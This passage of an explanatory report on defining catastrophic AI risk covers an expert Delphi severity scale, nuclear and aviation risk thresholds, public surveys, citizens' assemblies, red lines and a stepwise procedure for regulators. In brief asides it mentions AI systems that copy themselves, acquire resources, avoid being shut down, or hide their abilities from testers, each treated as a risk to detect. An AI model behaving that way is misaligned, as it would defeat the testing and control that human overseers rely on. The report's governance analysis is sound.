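| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
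| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level. The highest chances were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel thought both would fall to 12% with pragmatic precautions. It thought environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and the centralisation of power (11%) would also stay above 10% with these precautions, and none of the 24 risks would fall below 5%.

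The organisers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague because they feared that a specific budget would anchor people's answers. They accept that the experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21% to 12% therefore suggests that the panel thinks policy can help, but it doesn't show which policy a government should adopt.

### What the panel agreed on

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They applied this test to ratings of which groups are vulnerable to each risk and which are responsible for dealing with it. The panel agreed most often at the extremes of the scale. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". For most risks, the experts also agreed that developers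 of general-purpose AI had a high responsibility to act.

The organisers did not apply the consensus test to severity, because the experts had spread probability across the levels instead of giving single ratings. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level, especially for risks with no history to learn from, such as misalignment.

The order of the risks also depends on the measure. The five with the highest average severity score between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, but their chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. When all the experts listed the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of the lists.

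The organisers offer two explanations for the mismatch. People may find risks outside their own field more striking, or they may care about something that the severity scale leaves out. If the second explanation is right, the scale should cover another kind of harm. A group should therefore ask its members why the two lists differ before choosing between the lists.

### Problems with the scale

The organisers adapted the scale from earlier work, tested it on six experts, and gave it to everyone else to use, so the panel never had to agree on what a catastrophe is. The organisers think settling the scale itself would take a separate Delphi study.

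One flaw is the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, which also appears in the scale for property damage. Plausible losses fall inside it, such as the $35 billion that LEAP's median expert expects Americans to lose to cyber-enabled crime in 2028. If two experts were both certain of a loss that size, one could put 0 points on "catastrophic" and the other 100, depending on which way they rounded.

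The organisers also doubt that the examples at each level are equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of more than 1 million. Lower down the scale, an authoritarian takeover shares a level with a loss of $100 million. Experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm would reach, so the easiest threshold to cross determines the rating. Two experts could therefore both give a 15% chance of catastrophe when one is thinking of mass death and the other of a year of costly fraud.

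The list of risks above the 10% line could easily change too. The organisers call the line a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 12.8%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a different sample of experts might have put it below the line.

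A group has to decide whose harm counts before it asks anyone how bad the harm would be. Harm to AI systems was one of the 24 risks, but the scale did not cover it, so the organisers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and some were unsure whether they were rating harm to AI or to people. The organisers left the results out of their main charts and warned against reading the low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

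The scale includes recoverability in only a few places. It rates "irreversible habitat damage" as severe but authoritarian lock-in, which is also hard to reverse, as catastrophic. Its levels for deaths and money don't depend on recovery.

### How nuclear power and aviation set tolerable risk

Even with a perfect scale, a government would need a *risk threshold* to decide what to do about a 12% chance of catastrophe. A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity beyond which a risk is unacceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the numerical analysis of risk, posed the problem as "How safe is safe enough?" In 1969 he estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them.

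*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries answer Starr's question. In aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have a given failure of this kind about once in 20 years. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

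The nuclear figures measure *individual risk*, the chance that one particular person dies in a year. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes this from *societal risk*, the chance of an event that kills many people. Suppose a million people live near a plant and each has a 1 in a million chance per year of being killed by it. The plant might kill about one of them a year, or it might have a 1 in a million chance each year of an accident that kills them all. The individual risk is the same in both cases, so regulators need a separate limit for large accidents.

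They often set it with an *F-N diagram*, which plots how frequently (F) accidents kill at least a given number of people (N). Suppose a plant could have three kinds of accident.

| Deaths | Chance per year | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.111% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.011% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |

Each kind of accident adds 0.01 expected deaths a year, so a regulator who looked only at expected deaths would treat them alike. A regulator using an F-N diagram would judge each against separate limits. A British standard that Koessler and colleagues cite treats a yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and acceptable below 1 in a million. The plant's chance of 1 in 100,000 is between the two, so the operator would have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until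 the next one would cost far more than it was worth.

Switzerland's limits for the same number of deaths are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The plant would exceed the upper limit 10,000 times over, so Britain and Switzerland can use the same method on the same plant and get opposite answers. The Swiss limit falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, while the British one falls only tenfold, so Switzerland is much more averse to large accidents.

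Saeri and colleagues say that many frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The British standard supports this. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, more than 200 times the upper limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people, and the Delphi panel's threshold for deaths is a million. The British limit applies to a single site, whereas the panel was rating the whole world's AI, but if 20 companies shared the risk equally, each would still exceed the limit about tenfold. A bigger weakness in the comparison is that a catastrophe on the Delphi scale may involve no deaths, and an F-N diagram can't represent a financial crash or the loss of a democracy.

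### From tolerable risk to a test for AI models

Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for risk thresholds to be used to decide automatically whether a company may release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that testers can measure, and relying mainly on those for release decisions.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model makes possible a biological attack killing 1,000 people. Intelligence agencies estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that novices attempt such an attack. The model passes if it raises their chance of success by no more than 10 percentage points, since 0.001 × 0.1 is 1 in 10,000. Testers can estimate the increase by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. If the agencies are wrong and the chance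 of an attempt is 1 in 100, the permitted increase shrinks to one percentage point, so the regulator should publish the agencies' estimate along with the limit.

Company policies seldom include such a calculation. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which describes the help a model gives somebody making a biological weapon, aren't tied to a number that a regulator could enforce consistently. In the example above, "meaningful" would be anything over 10 points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its policy implied a limit without stating one. It recommended that the developer state the greatest risk it would accept, ideally as a probability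 and a severity.

Many companies instead judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises them for using different baselines. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% when attackers have only a search engine, 1.2% with the models already on sale, and 1.3% with a new one. The new model adds 0.3 percentage points compared with the search engine but only 0.1 compared with its rivals. If every company compared its new model with those already on sale, ten releases could each add an acceptable 0.1 points and together add a full point, as much as the original 1% risk.

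Newer proposals return to the methods of nuclear engineers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that current assessments rely on selective tests and undocumented assumptions, and that assessors should look systematically at the paths by which an AI system could harm society. Other researchers would sort risks into tiers defined by numbers. These methods make a threshold easier to check, but choosing the threshold is still a judgement about values. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* criticises AI developers for making this choice themselves and for using the vocabulary of safety engineering to describe limits that society never accepted.

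### Asking the public

A regulator can ask people what risks they would accept. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

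The last two answers are more useful for setting a threshold because in them people weigh safety against something else they want. They also show that asking the public has limits, since no threshold near 1% will satisfy everyone if half the public rejects a 1% risk even for enormous benefits.

Noetel compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. This turns forecasts of a possible catastrophe into an average of roughly 600,000 deaths a year, about 4,000 times the toll from commercial flights. But daily crashes would kill people steadily, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill nobody for decades and then hundreds of millions at once, or might never happen. Someone could reasonably care more about one of these risks than the other.

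People's estimates of probability are less useful for this purpose, because ordinary people know what they would give up to avoid a disaster but have no special knowledge of how likely one is. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), American voters thought society-wide AI disasters more likely than experts did, but in LEAP's 2026 survey, the public gave an event that kills 50 people a lower probability than experts did.

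A *citizens' assembly* gives people time to learn about an issue and debate it, whereas a survey records their first reactions. Its organisers select members of the public at random so that the group resembles the population, and the members make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one held in Switzerland in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran it with researchers at the University of Geneva and the organisation Demoscan, and also drew on a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The members chose five major issues and set two objectives for each, with proposals for politicians and for society. They thought AI might be developing too fast for politics and called for action without delay.

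A smaller inquiry by the group Project Save the World spent five weeks on the risks of AI and reached its recommendations by consensus. The first was to stop data centres from taking water and energy that people and ecosystems need, according to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026). Lists of AI catastrophes often leave out environmental harm, but the Delphi experts also put it among the five risks that would stay above 10% with precautions.

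Lists of issues help to decide which harms a definition should cover, but a regulator also needs to know how much of each harm people would tolerate. A *deliberative poll*, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, would suit that question. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefings and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. Putting the Australian questions to such a group could show whether people still refuse a 1% risk after a weekend of discussion.

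Some proposals would give deliberation a permanent role. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for Britain. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes one that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly from pressure, but an independent assembly could not enforce its decisions unless governments had promised in advance to follow them.

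### Red lines

A group can also agree on a few prohibitions without estimating any probabilities. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The campaign's examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and developing systems that can copy themselves without permission or that nobody can switch off immediately.

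The organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. They report that the same six concerns came up in all six workshops, held in five countries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the safety of children. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of agreement, because most people who attend a workshop on red lines favour having them. It is also easier to agree on a topic than on where to draw the line within it.

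The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. A regulator would then not have to prove that a model is dangerous before stopping it. But no finite set of tests can show that a model will never do something, so governments would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

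Governments have moved more slowly than the campaign hoped. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. They did not specify the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In November, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a text supporting independent assessments and mechanisms for interrupting models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, according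 to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline is almost a year after the campaign's.

UN talks in Geneva the same month covered lethal autonomous weapons, one of the six recurring concerns. Seven countries, not led by any military superpower, proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. The conference agreed only to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, which want more freedom to develop such weapons.

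Yet the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would make a military power give up an advantage it is already pursuing. The "lowest common denominator" is therefore easiest to find where a prohibition requires signatories to give up little, and agreeing that an outcome would be terrible may not be enough.

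### Who should decide

Experts are the best people to estimate what a model can do, but they have no special authority on how many deaths are as bad as a permanent dictatorship. The Delphi panel also did not represent the people at risk, since 79% of its members came from Europe or North America.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. A regulator answers to an elected government, has to give reasons, and can be overruled by a court, while companies have an interest in a lenient threshold. But many people don't trust their regulators either. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent, yet in one survey they trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to set limits.

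The people most exposed to a harm have the strongest claim to say how bad it is. The Delphi experts rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for preventing them. Whoever sets the threshold may therefore lose little if it is too lax. In SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, the Singapore delegates wanted oversight to involve representatives of potential victims. Present victims can't speak for everyone a future disaster might hurt, so a random sample of the population should also take part.

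These strengths suggest dividing the work. A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll could advise on which harms count and how much risk is tolerable, and experts could estimate the risks. A regulator would then set the threshold, publish reasons for any departure from the public's advice, and take responsibility for the result. Legislators would still have to give the regulator its powers and budget.

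### A procedure assembled from these cases

The steps below draw on the Delphi study, the practice of nuclear and aviation regulators, and the questions that the Singapore delegates raised. Nobody has tested the full sequence. Suppose, for example, that an energy regulator is considering whether utilities may let AI agents switch power lines on and off without a person's approval.

1. **Name the decision.** The regulator asks whether utilities may use the agents in this way, which is much easier to answer than whether AI is a catastrophic risk. A definition made for one decision can differ from a definition made for another. Fifty deaths may be a sensible trigger for SB 53's duty to disclose risks, but too low for a worldwide ban.
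2. **Fix the period and the kinds of harm.** The group chooses a five-year licence period and counts deaths and economic damage from blackouts. It also decides whether a hundred small blackouts with the same cause count as one event.
3. **Set the anchors.** Each level of severity starts where the one below ends. Members then check whether the examples at a given level seem equally bad to them. If they would much rather lose $1 billion than 100 lives, those two figures don't belong together.
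4. **Rate recoverability separately.** For each scenario, engineers estimate how long it would take to restore both the power and human control of the grid.
5. **Publish the spread of estimates.** Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a blackout that kills at least 100 people. Six say 0.01%, two say 0.5% and two say 5%. The median is 0.01% and the mean is about 1.1%, so a threshold of 0.1% is crossed only if the regulator uses the mean. The regulator should pick the rule before seeing the numbers. One option is to act whenever at least a quarter of the experts are above the threshold, as four of the ten are here.
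6. **Tie each level to an action.** A label that changes nothing invites an argument about words.
7. **Review the result.** The group sets a date for revising the thresholds and also reopens them after any serious incident. It should not change a threshold just because a particular company is about to cross it.

The sixth step might produce this table for scenarios that pass the probability threshold.

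| Deaths in the blackout | Engineers could restore power and control within a week | Restoring them would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 99 | Utilities report every fault | A person approves each action |
| 100 to 999 | A person approves each action | Independent testers examine the agent before use |
| 1,000 or more | Independent testers examine the agent before use | Utilities may not use the agent |

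The table resembles a risk matrix, but nobody multiplies the scores or uses them to rank harms. It treats 1,000 deaths and 1 million deaths alike, which is acceptable only if the regulator would respond to both in the same way. If members would ban the agent outright at a million deaths however fast the recovery, they should add a row for that level. They don't need separate rows for differences that wouldn't change the action.

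The procedure works less well for harms that build up slowly, because the group may not know what to count. The Singapore delegates suggested watching several warning signs at once, including job losses, lawsuits, fake content and demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A group could tie actions to those signs in the same way, though it would have less evidence for choosing the level that triggers each action.

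### Agreeing on action without agreeing on probability

People who expect different futures can still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Suppose governments promised now to suspend work on such models if testers found those abilities, and that a suspension would cost $100 billion. The sceptic would expect the promise to cost 1% of that, or $1 billion. The sceptics also forecast that their estimate of the risk would rise about tenfold if testers did find those abilities. The sceptic can therefore accept the same rule as someone who thinks the finding is likely and wants the rule in place before it arrives.

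The group would still have to agree on the test. Sceptics would worry about false alarms that stop useful work, and concerned researchers would worry about a model that hides its abilities or a result that comes too late. But the group can address these worries by negotiating who runs the tests, how often, and what happens when a result is unclear. These questions are easier to settle than the chance of extinction by 2100.

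A group can also agree on measures whose burden is small compared with even the lowest credible estimate of the harm. Incident reporting is one, since it helps both people who fear rogue AI and people who fear careless companies. The Delphi experts reached consensus on many questions of responsibility while disagreeing sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so a government could assign duties to developers without waiting for experts to agree on the odds.

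None of this works for a policy with large downsides that start immediately, such as a ten-year delay to advanced AI. As in the break-even example, the two sides still have to argue about whether the probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the policy.
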